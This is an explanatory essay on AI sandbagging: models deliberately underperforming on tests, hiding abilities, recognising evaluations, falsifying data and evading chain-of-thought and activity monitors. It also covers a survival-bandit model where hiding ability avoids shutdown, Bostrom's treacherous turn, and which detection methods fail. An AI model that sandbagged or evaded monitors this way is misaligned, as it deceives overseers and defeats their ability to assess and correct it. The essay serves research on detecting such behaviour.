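### Apples in a closed box

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who know more than their customers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside. The seller may say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold him to what he said.

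If the seller says that the box contains at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six. If it held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, she should conclude that the box is empty, since even a seller with three apples would have mentioned them. A seller who understands this will tell her the exact number.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman's best plan is to disclose everything.

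By the same reasoning, a system that gains by looking strong should solve the hardest problems it can, so the level where it stops is probably its limit. Likewise, if a company leaves out a benchmark score, people may suspect that the score was bad.

This reasoning has exceptions even when everyone wants to look good. It requires the buyer to know that the seller has counted the apples, and a system may not know what it can do. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that announcing good news can also make someone look bad, because people with little else to boast about have the most reason to do so. They tested their predictions by looking at which academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

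The argument might also seem to work in reverse. Suppose a tax inspector charges the seller for every apple, so the seller wants to appear to have few. The inspector can assume that a silent seller has 100. A seller with only six will then open the box to prove it, and the inspector again learns the truth.

A tester can't establish the full extent of a system's abilities by asking it questions. Suppose the test has 100 problems. A system that solves six has shown that it can solve at least those six. If it solves only three and says it can't solve the rest, it may be telling the truth or it may be able to solve all 100. An honest system that can solve only three can't prove this, because a more capable one could give exactly the same answers. Assuming that every system that stops at three could solve all 100 doesn't help either, since the tester would then overestimate the honest ones.

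Milgrom's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A tester would like to check the corresponding statement about ability, "I have done everything I can", but Mahran's results suggest that she can't do so from behaviour alone. A test can expose a false claim to an ability, but a system that falsely denies having one can fail the test on purpose.

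### An agent with something to lose

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) calculates when an AI agent benefits from underperforming. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines or "one-armed bandits", a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payouts. In this version, the agent survives only if it also avoids being too successful.

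The agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability. In each test, it chooses one of five options and receives a danger score from 0 to 90. The most dangerous option scores 78.4 on average and the least dangerous scores 2.4. Dyer and colleagues assume that the agent wants to do dangerous things, so its score is also its reward. If its total score reaches a limit, the testers shut it down and it loses all the reward it has collected. If it stays below the limit, they release it, and it can choose the most dangerous option at every step from then on.

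With a limit of 200 points, an agent that always chose its favourite option would usually be shut down within about three tests, so it does best to choose the least dangerous option most of the time and wait for its release. With a limit of 1,000, it does best to choose its favourite option for roughly the first five to ten tests and then choose less dangerous ones. The longer the agent expects to be free after the tests, the more it gains from being careful during them.

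Dyer and colleagues also propose a way to detect it. The tester calculates how probable the observed scores would be from an agent following the best plan, and how probable they would be from an agent capable only of the least dangerous option. The ratio of the two probabilities shows which explanation fits better. She can do this from the scores alone, without looking inside the system.

In 10,000 simulated sets of scores for each kind of agent, the method separated the two kinds almost perfectly with a limit of 500, even when the hiding agent expected 10<sup>200</sup> steps of freedom. A capable agent allowed that much danger uses a good deal of it, while an incapable one seldom scores at all.

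With a limit of 100, the method became "almost useless" once the agent expected as few as 100 steps of freedom. To stay below such a low limit, the agent has to choose the least dangerous option nearly all the time. This makes it easy to imitate an agent with no other option, because their scores are much the same.

The strict limit is also unfair to harmless agents, because testers would shut down more than half of them. An agent that always chose the least dangerous option would average 120 points over 50 tests if there were no limit, and the model's probabilities imply that it would reach 100 points about 55% of the time.

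Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how long it will be free afterwards. This would help in their model, but a capable system might guess both. Their method also requires the tester to know what the agent wants and to assume that it plans perfectly. They accept that an advanced agent might anticipate the method and hide its ability more subtly. Their model is best taken as proof that underperforming can be rational. It doesn't show how many real systems have a motive to underperform.

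### Would an intelligent machine hide its intelligence?

Some people think that any intelligent machine would hide its ability. A speaker in Big Think's *An Intelligent Machine Would Never Reveal to Us Its Intelligence* argues that it would "play dumber than it really is" and that this would make the Turing test meaningless. In a popular version of the idea from the novel *River of Gods*, quoted in Goodreads' *Turing Test Quotes*, any AI that could pass the test is "smart enough to know to fail it".

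The saying assumes that an intelligent system has a reason to hide its intelligence. A pool hustler loses the first few games on purpose so that his opponent will raise the stakes. An equally good player in a tournament has no reason to lose, and isn't less intelligent for winning. The AI systems that proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 showed an ability that almost no human has. The saying could still be true of them if they were hiding even greater abilities, but then it would be consistent with anything a machine did.

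In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of why an AI might hide its ability. The passage, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is too strong to stop. Until then, it has strong reason to avoid alarming the people who could switch it off.

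Bostrom's passage is mostly about an AI that hides its aims. In his main story, the AI does well in its tests, which persuades the researchers to release it. But the same motive could lead a system to hide an ability that would frighten them. Bostrom also imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way. The engineers shut it down, think they have learned something valuable and put more trust in their next system, which has similar goals.

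A system could also look weak for a more ordinary reason, to avoid legal restrictions by scoring below the level that triggers them. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) points out that laws such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly use capability levels to decide which systems need extra scrutiny.

Models are also under strong pressure to show their ability, because developers train them to get higher scores and replace the ones that do badly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that chasing benchmark scores already shapes how developers build models, sometimes at the expense of usefulness. A model that consistently failed on purpose during training would probably not keep doing so, since training strengthens whatever earns a better score. Developers would not release a model that seemed useless after training.

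A system with something to hide would therefore have to be selective. It would need to do well in training and in ordinary work but badly in tests of whatever might alarm people. This takes evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and some idea of what the testers are looking for. (Researchers have already got models to underperform selectively by prompting or training them to do so.)

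A system hiding its ability would also have to fail convincingly. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* lists some possible signs of hiding: uneven results on equally difficult tasks, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and worse performance on tests than in real work. Uneven results are weaker evidence of hiding in an AI system than in a person, because AI systems' abilities are often uneven anyway. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer is harder to explain without hiding, though it can be a careless mistake.

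Finally, the system would have to hide its ability consistently. If it succeeds on 99% of the occasions when the ability would otherwise show, its chance of never slipping over 500 independent occasions is less than 1%. One slip is enough to raise the lower bound on its ability, provided that someone notices it and rules out luck. A system with millions of users has many chances to slip, but most users aren't checking for slips.

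The philosopher John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)*, objects to Bostrom's argument on different grounds. He accepts that an intelligent system could hide its intentions and abilities for a very long time. But he thinks that if we take this possibility seriously, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. On that view, a dangerous AI might already exist and be concealing that it is dangerous.

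He is right that passing more safety tests, or failing more ability tests, can't reduce the probability of a perfect hider to zero. But the possibility of hiding isn't evidence that a system is hiding. Even in the example where every superhuman system hides, a failure raises the probability only from 10% to 10.5%, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting probability. That should be much lower if the system has no apparent motive to hide, or if other evidence, such as its design, suggests it is simple. If Deep Blue had lost every game to Kasparov, its programmers would have had no reason to suspect it was a superintelligence.

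## Do current AI systems hide ability, and can testers find it?

Researchers can instruct or train AI systems to hide an ability, but there is much less evidence that leading models do this on their own. Testers' methods for detecting hidden abilities are unreliable, so the scarcity of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Sandbagging on instruction

In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues got language models to fail questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on others, and gave "sandbagging" its current meaning in AI research. More capable models seem to be better at it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured each model's normal score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and then asked it to hit a different target score. Models that were better at reasoning and at following instructions were more prone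 to sandbag.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its new model's abilities and risks, describes a test of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a score that would not have looked suspicious on its own.

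OpenAI then checked whether a second AI model, the monitor, could catch the sandbagging by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still flagged nearly all the questions that Sol had failed on purpose, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it flagged none of Astra's deliberate failures. Merely telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made little difference on the weapons questions.

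The first layer of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system also did badly, although it had access to the models' answers and actions as well as their reasoning. It flagged almost none of the deliberate failures on the weapons questions, even when the models had no instructions to avoid detection. On the programming tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate failures, and only 2.1% when Astra had instructions to evade it. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

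One reason is that Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. When researchers asked for reasoning in an odd form, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra managed it in 60.9% of chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra also needs written reasoning less often. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra can solve, without writing any reasoning, about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was under four minutes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening.

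When Astra secretly worked on mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. But deliberately getting a multiple-choice question wrong may not take much reasoning, so a monitor might miss it.

Programming tasks seem harder to fail on purpose. Sol didn't underperform on the 50 programming tasks even when told to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag but then produced correct code. The paper suggests this is because code has to run. Astra's deliberate failures show that this doesn't always prevent sandbagging.

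Even researchers who prompt a model to sandbag have to decide which failures to count. In one test in *Propensities Please* (2026), the researchers tell the model in a note that it has answered ten questions correctly and that developers remove an ability from any model that gets more than ten right. They count a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and another model, given the full transcript, classifies the mistake as deliberate. This avoids counting honest mistakes, but it probably misses a model that fails on purpose without writing down why.

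### Models trained to sandbag

To test a detection method, researchers need models whose hidden ability they can measure. They often use password-locked models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a particular piece of text, the password. Researchers can then compare what the model does with the password to what a tester would see without it.

A developer's training can cause sandbagging unintentionally. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who tries to make a model forget something dangerous but only teaches it not to show the knowledge. The developer might then report in good faith that the model no longer has the ability.

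### Sandbagging without instruction

The best-known evidence that models sandbag without being told to comes from 2024. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put models in a situation where developers would remove their ability to do arithmetic if they scored high on an arithmetic test. Some models did worse on purpose, but the researchers had set up the situation to give them a motive.

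There is little sign of models hiding ability outside such experiments. In December 2025, UK AISI had no evidence of models sandbagging spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the institute's findings, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Anthropic reports that its monitoring of the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 also found no instances.

The strength of such a result depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose a monitor catches 2.1% of deliberate failures, as OpenAI's did in its worst programming result. If a model failed 30 tasks on purpose, the monitor would miss all of them about 53% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring may be much better, but finding no cases is weak evidence unless we know what share of cases the monitor would have caught.

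A newer result from Apollo comes closer to unprompted sandbagging. Apollo gave models a simulated research task about AI welfare, in which they had to label data. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm AI welfare. The task did not test ability, so this wasn't sandbagging in the usual sense, but it shows that recent models sometimes do a job wrongly on purpose.

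### How often do models recognise a test?

To sandbag selectively, a model must recognize when it is being tested, and models increasingly write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. In Apollo's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses awareness of being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models.

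Apollo's scenarios may look contrived because they are designed to tempt models into misbehaving. Rates of evaluation awareness are lower in ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff's records and had Astra and Sol continue them with simulated tools. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. In the original sessions, where a mix of models did real work, the rate was 0.76%, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

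All these figures are based only on what a model writes down, and Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol. Astra could therefore be recognising tests more often than reported.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In the same programming tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer, so voiced suspicion doesn't seem to explain its better behaviour. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and given how often the model suspected a test, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests to be substantial evidence in either direction.

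### Scoring worse than a guesser

Neuropsychologists use symptom validity tests to help detect patients who are faking impairment, for instance to win compensation after an accident. An examiner might show a patient 50 drawings, then 50 pairs of drawings, and ask which drawing in each pair the patient has seen before. A patient who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. A guesser has only about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer right, so a patient who scores 12 has almost certainly recognised many of the drawings and avoided choosing them.

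A faker who tosses a coin for every answer can't be distinguished from someone who remembers nothing. A clumsier faker will often escape too. If she remembers every drawing and deliberately gets each pair wrong with a probability of 60%, she will score 15 or below, and so be caught, only about 10% of the time. At 70%, she will be caught 57% of the time.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a score well below chance on a two-choice test as a near-certain sign of deliberate wrong answers, but one that is rare even among people who fake. Because the test often misses fakers, clinicians combine several tests and also set pass marks above chance. Someone with a real memory problem usually recognises most of the drawings, so the coin-tosser's score of 25 still looks suspicious. Clinicians can set these pass marks because they know how genuine patients score. This is harder with a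 new AI system, because testers have no group of honest systems known to have the same abilities.

Cacioli tried the method on three small language models, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. He told the models to "deliberately underperform" and to answer with a single letter. If they had avoided the right answers, their scores would have fallen below 10%, but the lowest score in any subject was 15.6%.

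Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly did not follow the instruction and gave the same answers as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions in each subject. The third, Llama, did get worse, but only because it started to choose options from the middle of the list, picking E or F 58% of the time whatever the question. When the right answer to a physics question was E, its accuracy rose by about 33 percentage points, even though it was supposed to fail.

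Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when Cacioli gave them a more precise instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's score in economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%. Both models had enough knowledge to score below chance, but they didn't do so when told to "underperform". Larger models might interpret that word differently.

Cacioli suggests looking for a change in which answer positions a model chooses. Llama's sudden preference for E and F would have been easy to spot. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) argues that such a pattern might reveal that a model is hiding its ability even when its score looks plausible. But honest models also favour some positions, so a tester needs to know how the model answers when it is trying. If it has been hiding its ability from the start, she may have no honest answers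 to compare.

Neither the original test nor a search for odd positions is likely to catch a model that aims for a believable score. Astra's deliberately lowered score was 68.9%, well above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

### Five models and two teams

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested the main detection methods in a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team had to work out which models sandbagged, and on which tests, without knowing how many of the models did so. For comparison, it had a small model it knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B.

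One model, Cedar, sandbagged on many tests by imitating a weaker model. Another, Oak, sandbagged only on a hacking test. The other three were honest, but the red team made them look odd in harmless ways so that the blue team couldn't win by accusing every strange model.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and inspect their internals. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train them. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model that it was a sandbagger.

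| Model | What the red team had made | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small comparison model | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak, and even then it was more suspicious of a reasoning test that Oak took honestly than of the hacking test. It accused all three honest models and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its percentages were probably exaggerated, because it had to give a sandbagger at least 90% to win, but its verdicts were still worse than random guesses.

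Most of the team's mistakes came from questioning the models from outside. The team read transcripts and used AI agents to search them for suspicious errors. Cedar's errors looked like those of a weaker model, so the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. It did find much that seemed suspicious in the honest models' transcripts. One agent flagged Baobab's score of "almost exactly 50%" on a science test as suspicious and mistook its nonsensical arithmetic for deliberate sabotage.

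Yew was the same model that the blue team used as its honest comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's failures suspicious. A person who has heard that a chatbot is brilliant could easily make the same mistake and take a wrong answer as a sign that the chatbot is hiding its ability.

The team also tried to raise the models' scores with different prompts, including some with Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagger would improve more than an honest model. But Cedar improved less than Yew did, and irrelevant prompts sometimes helped honest models. Asking the models about their own sandbagging didn't work either.

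Inspecting the models' internals worked better. The blue team used probes, simple statistical classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and trained them to distinguish a model playing an honest character from the same model playing a dishonest one. The probes indicated deception in Cedar across many tests, and more strongly than in any other model, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and they didn't work on Oak.

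Training was the most effective method. The blue team took one correct answer from a stronger model, trained a suspect on it repeatedly and checked whether the suspect's score on that test rose. Cedar's score rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, and the team changed its mind and concluded that Cedar was hiding ability. The team ran out of time to train Yew, so it continued to suspect that model. It also didn't have time to train Oak on a hacking example, and it wrongly decided that Oak was probably honest. In the end, the team judged two of the five models correctly, Cedar and Maple.

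Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training can't have come from the ability the red team had hidden. Presumably Oak also learned from the example how to use the tools properly.

Honest models can improve for the same reason. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, and the blue team still suspected it. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves. A large improvement shows that a model can do better, but not that it was failing on purpose.

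A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not care why it failed before, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test. This removes sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it, but the examples have to be close to the test. Training Cedar on one test often improved its results on others, but this didn't work for Oak, which sandbagged on only one test. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either model.

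The game may make detection look harder than it is, because the red team built sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that had to plan its failures might reveal the plan in its chain of thought. In an easier practice game, the red team had made its two sandbaggers by training on the outputs of models told to underperform. The blue team identified one of them and flagged no normal models by mistake.

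In another respect, the game may make the problem look easier than it is, because a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might resist training in a way that a password-locked one doesn't. The two games also involved only one blue team and ten models, which is too few to show how often any method would succeed.

### Noise and attention heads

Other methods interfere with the network directly. In 2024 Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally makes a model perform worse. But if sandbagging depends on a part of the network that is easily disrupted, the noise may damage that part first and raise the score.

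Taylor and colleagues had found that adding noise roughly doubled the scores of models that were underperforming because they had been told to. It worked less well on Cedar and Oak. At the best noise level, their scores rose by an average of about 9% on tests where they were sandbagging and about 4% on tests where they were already performing well. That difference is too small to help a tester much, especially since she would have to run each test many times with different noise.

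A newer method targets attention heads, the components that carry information between the words of a text. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied four models, each with more than a thousand heads. They recorded each head's activity on the same 400 questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a prompt that encouraged wrong answers. Then they grouped the heads that tended to vary together.

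The links within these groups weakened when any of the four models sandbagged, under all four ways of grouping the heads. The differences were small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points on the researchers' measure of connection, but larger than those produced by rewording the honest instructions. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered some of the hidden ability, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

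The researchers recovered more by training small adjustments to those heads on a few correct answers. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU while sandbagging and after each treatment. For ordinary training, it shows the better of two versions, except for Llama, for which they report only one.

| Model | Sandbagging | Noise | Ordinary training | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
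| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

Training the selected heads worked best each time, though only slightly better than ordinary training, and its results varied less from one attempt to the next. Noise helped three models and had no effect on the fourth. A much simpler method, showing the model five worked examples in the prompt, was sometimes enough. It raised Qwen's score to 73% but lowered Mistral's from 24% to 16%.

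Training the selected heads made a bigger difference with two password-locked versions of Mistral, getting both to about 52%, while ordinary training got them only to between 18% and 39%. This is a reason not to rely too much on the auditing game, where a single correct answer was enough to recover everything that Cedar and Oak were hiding. On the two Mistral models, putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as training the heads and didn't require access to the network's internals.

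Some of the models in the main experiment also sandbagged rather crudely. On a set of mostly four-choice science questions, Llama got 6.5% right, far below the 25% that guessing would give. A symptom validity test would have detected this from the answers alone.

Niyigaba and colleagues don't claim that weaker links between heads cause sandbagging. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that auditors could use its account of the causes to recover hidden ability, but others could use it to train sandbagging that is harder to undo.

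### What access does a tester need?

The methods need very different access to a system.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Symptom validity test | Many multiple-choice questions with known answers |
| Monitoring the reasoning | The full chain of thought |
| Probes | The network's internal activity, and examples of honest and dishonest answers |
| Noise | Permission to change the weights, and many repeated runs |
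| Switching off attention heads | The internal activity, and a comparison between trying and not trying |
| Training | Permission to train the model, and at least one correct answer |

Anyone with enough computing power can do all this to a model whose weights are public. The companies behind the most capable models usually keep the weights private, and even professional testers may get limited access. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought on only two of its three days, and it never saw Sol's. When UK AISI ran long hacking simulations through the programming interface available to users, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

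A person who only talks to a chatbot can't inspect the model's internal activity, alter its weights or train it. Any reasoning it shows her may be only a summary. She could still paste in 50 two-choice questions and count the right answers, which might expose a model that was deliberately choosing wrong ones.

Being allowed to train a model is not always enough, because testers also need correct answers to train it on. These are easy to supply for a science exam, but Taylor and colleagues note that a good example may be impossible to produce for open-ended research. A developer could instead reward the model whenever it does well, if someone can judge the results. But rewards can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so they may never bring out an ability that it always withholds. And if a system can do something that no human or other machine can, nobody has an example to train it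 on.

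## Can anyone show that a system is no more capable than it looks?

To be sure that a system isn't hiding an ability, testers need an upper bound on what it can do, and they can't get one from its behaviour alone. Some computer scientists have argued that the limits of computing make such a bound impossible to establish. Their theorem is about a method that would work on every possible program, so it doesn't settle what testers can find out about a particular one. In practice, testers rely on indirect evidence, such as how capable earlier models were, and the case for the safety of today's most capable models depends on such evidence.

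### Programs that may never finish

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. They start from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. This can be very hard. For example, a program that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would run forever, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that no counterexample exists.

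Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone claims to have written a program, Oracle, that always predicts this correctly. A critic could then write a program, Contrary, that uses Oracle to predict whether Contrary itself will finish. Contrary runs forever if Oracle predicts that it will finish, and stops if Oracle predicts that it will run forever, so Oracle is wrong in both cases.

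Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program that runs another program, T, and harms people if and only if T finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether a program is harmful could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, which is impossible.

The argument applies to many properties besides harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no method can tell for every password checker whether it accepts only one password. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to the property "display superintelligence" and conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

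For example, a hypothetical program called Sleeper runs T and, if T finishes, starts to answer questions as a superintelligence would. If T does finish, a tester who waits long enough will see a brilliant answer and know what Sleeper can do. If T never finishes, she will never be sure, because it might still finish in the next minute. So even in pure mathematics, testing can reveal a hidden ability but can't rule one out.

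### Does Rice's theorem apply to intelligence?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem does not in general settle such questions. It covers only what he calls semantic traits, which depend entirely on the answers a program gives. For example, having exactly 12 internal states isn't a semantic trait, and anyone can check for it by counting the states.

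Fox suspects that intelligence isn't a semantic trait either, because it depends partly on speed. He imagines a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. Its answers might be just as good, but people would be less inclined to call it intelligent. A programmer can slow any program down without changing its answers by adding steps that do nothing. If speed matters, every intelligent program has a slower version that gives the same answers but isn't intelligent, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

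He is more confident of this for superintelligent machines, which he defines as far surpassing every person in every intellectual activity. Some of those activities require speed. In bullet chess, for example, each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. Fox presents this as a conjecture. He doesn't claim to know how to detect superintelligence, and concludes only that the question remains open.

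Fox seems to be right about Rice's theorem, but a speed limit doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. He proves that some traits the theorem doesn't cover are undecidable anyway. A small change to Sleeper gives another example. The new version runs T for one step per character of the question, so a question of 300 characters gives T 300 steps. If T finishes in that time, the new version gives a superintelligent answer. Otherwise it replies that it doesn't know. It is always quick, but whether it ever gives a superintelligent answer still depends on whether T ever finishes.

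A definition could avoid this by limiting the questions as well as the time. If only questions of up to 500 characters counted, a tester could in theory ask them all, so a correct method would exist. But there are more than 10<sup>715</sup> such questions, so the method, like Shannon and McCarthy's lookup table, would be useless in practice. Whether superintelligence is decidable therefore has little to do with whether anyone can detect it.

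### One program at a time

Undecidability means that no single method is right about every program, but people can still be right about a particular one. For example, anyone who reads the one line of code in a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it is not superintelligent.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of their problem with busy beavers, small programs that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before they stop. The record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 marks, after 47,176,870 steps. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 mathematicians believed that about 40 remaining five-state programs would never stop but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every remaining case and proved that the record couldn't be beaten. They combined methods that each worked on some of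 the programs and dealt with the hardest ones individually.

Programmers can also write software in a restricted way that lets them prove what it will do, and they have done this for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics. Fox points out that people build AI systems, so in theory they can decide what goes into them. He concedes that this is little comfort at present, because developers don't understand how their most advanced models work.

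People use most software without proof that it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet everyone is confident enough for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. This claim is much more modest than their theorem, and more useful because it makes the question one of evidence.

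Fox argues that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. Even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem for every program. Both limits are far too high to reassure anyone worried about what a machine might do.

### Computing power and forecasts

A tester who knows how a developer made a model can estimate its ability without asking it anything. The most basic figure is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A small model that runs on a phone is very unlikely to be hiding the ability to design a working jet engine if models trained with a thousand times as much compute still can't do it.

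The amount of compute used to train a model gives a rough upper bound on its ability, which the model can't lower by failing tests on purpose. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute, so an amount that was reassuring two years ago may no longer be. They can also let a finished model work on a problem for longer, or run many copies of it together. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a company has used.

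Testers can instead extend the trend in earlier models' results. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, did this when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on its ability quickly (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could complete, and METR couldn't find a bound. To find one by testing alone, it would have had to develop more hard tasks.

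The results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on trend, as was a little additional information from Anthropic. METR also saw the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information.

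Testing played an even smaller part for the next version, Mythos 5.1. In September METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on trends and on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Such evidence depends less on the model's cooperation than a direct test does, but it requires the company to cooperate.

The best-known trend is in the length of tasks that models can complete, which METR measures by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR originally estimated that this length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a model can complete ten-hour tasks, its successor a year later should be able to complete tasks of about 33 hours. If the successor fails at everything over 30 hours, its failures are probably genuine, but a tester should look for a reason if it fails at everything over two hours.

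The forecast depends on the assumed pace of progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. If that halved the doubling time to three and a half months, the successor could manage tasks of about 108 hours. A tester who still expected 33 hours would see nothing unusual if the model hid more than two thirds of what it could do.

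Progress can also come in jumps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases. A forecast based on earlier models would have been much too low. Mythos Preview showed its improvement, but if it had hidden the improvement by scoring as forecast, comparing its scores with the trend would not have revealed it.

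Scores measure performance, so in theory the trend would look just as smooth if every model had shown only half of its ability. This is hard to believe, since the early models could barely write a consistent paragraph, let alone plan to fail. If later models had started to hide their ability, their scores should have dropped below the trend at that point, unless their ability had jumped by about enough to make up for it. The remaining possibility is that a model knows the forecast and aims for it. GPT-6 Astra scored a plausible 68.9% on the weapons questions when OpenAI told it to underperform, which suggests that hitting a believable score isn't hard.

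### Sibling models

Two models that the same company built in similar ways at about the same time should have similar abilities. If one does far worse at a single subject, it may be hiding its ability, or its training may have covered that subject less.

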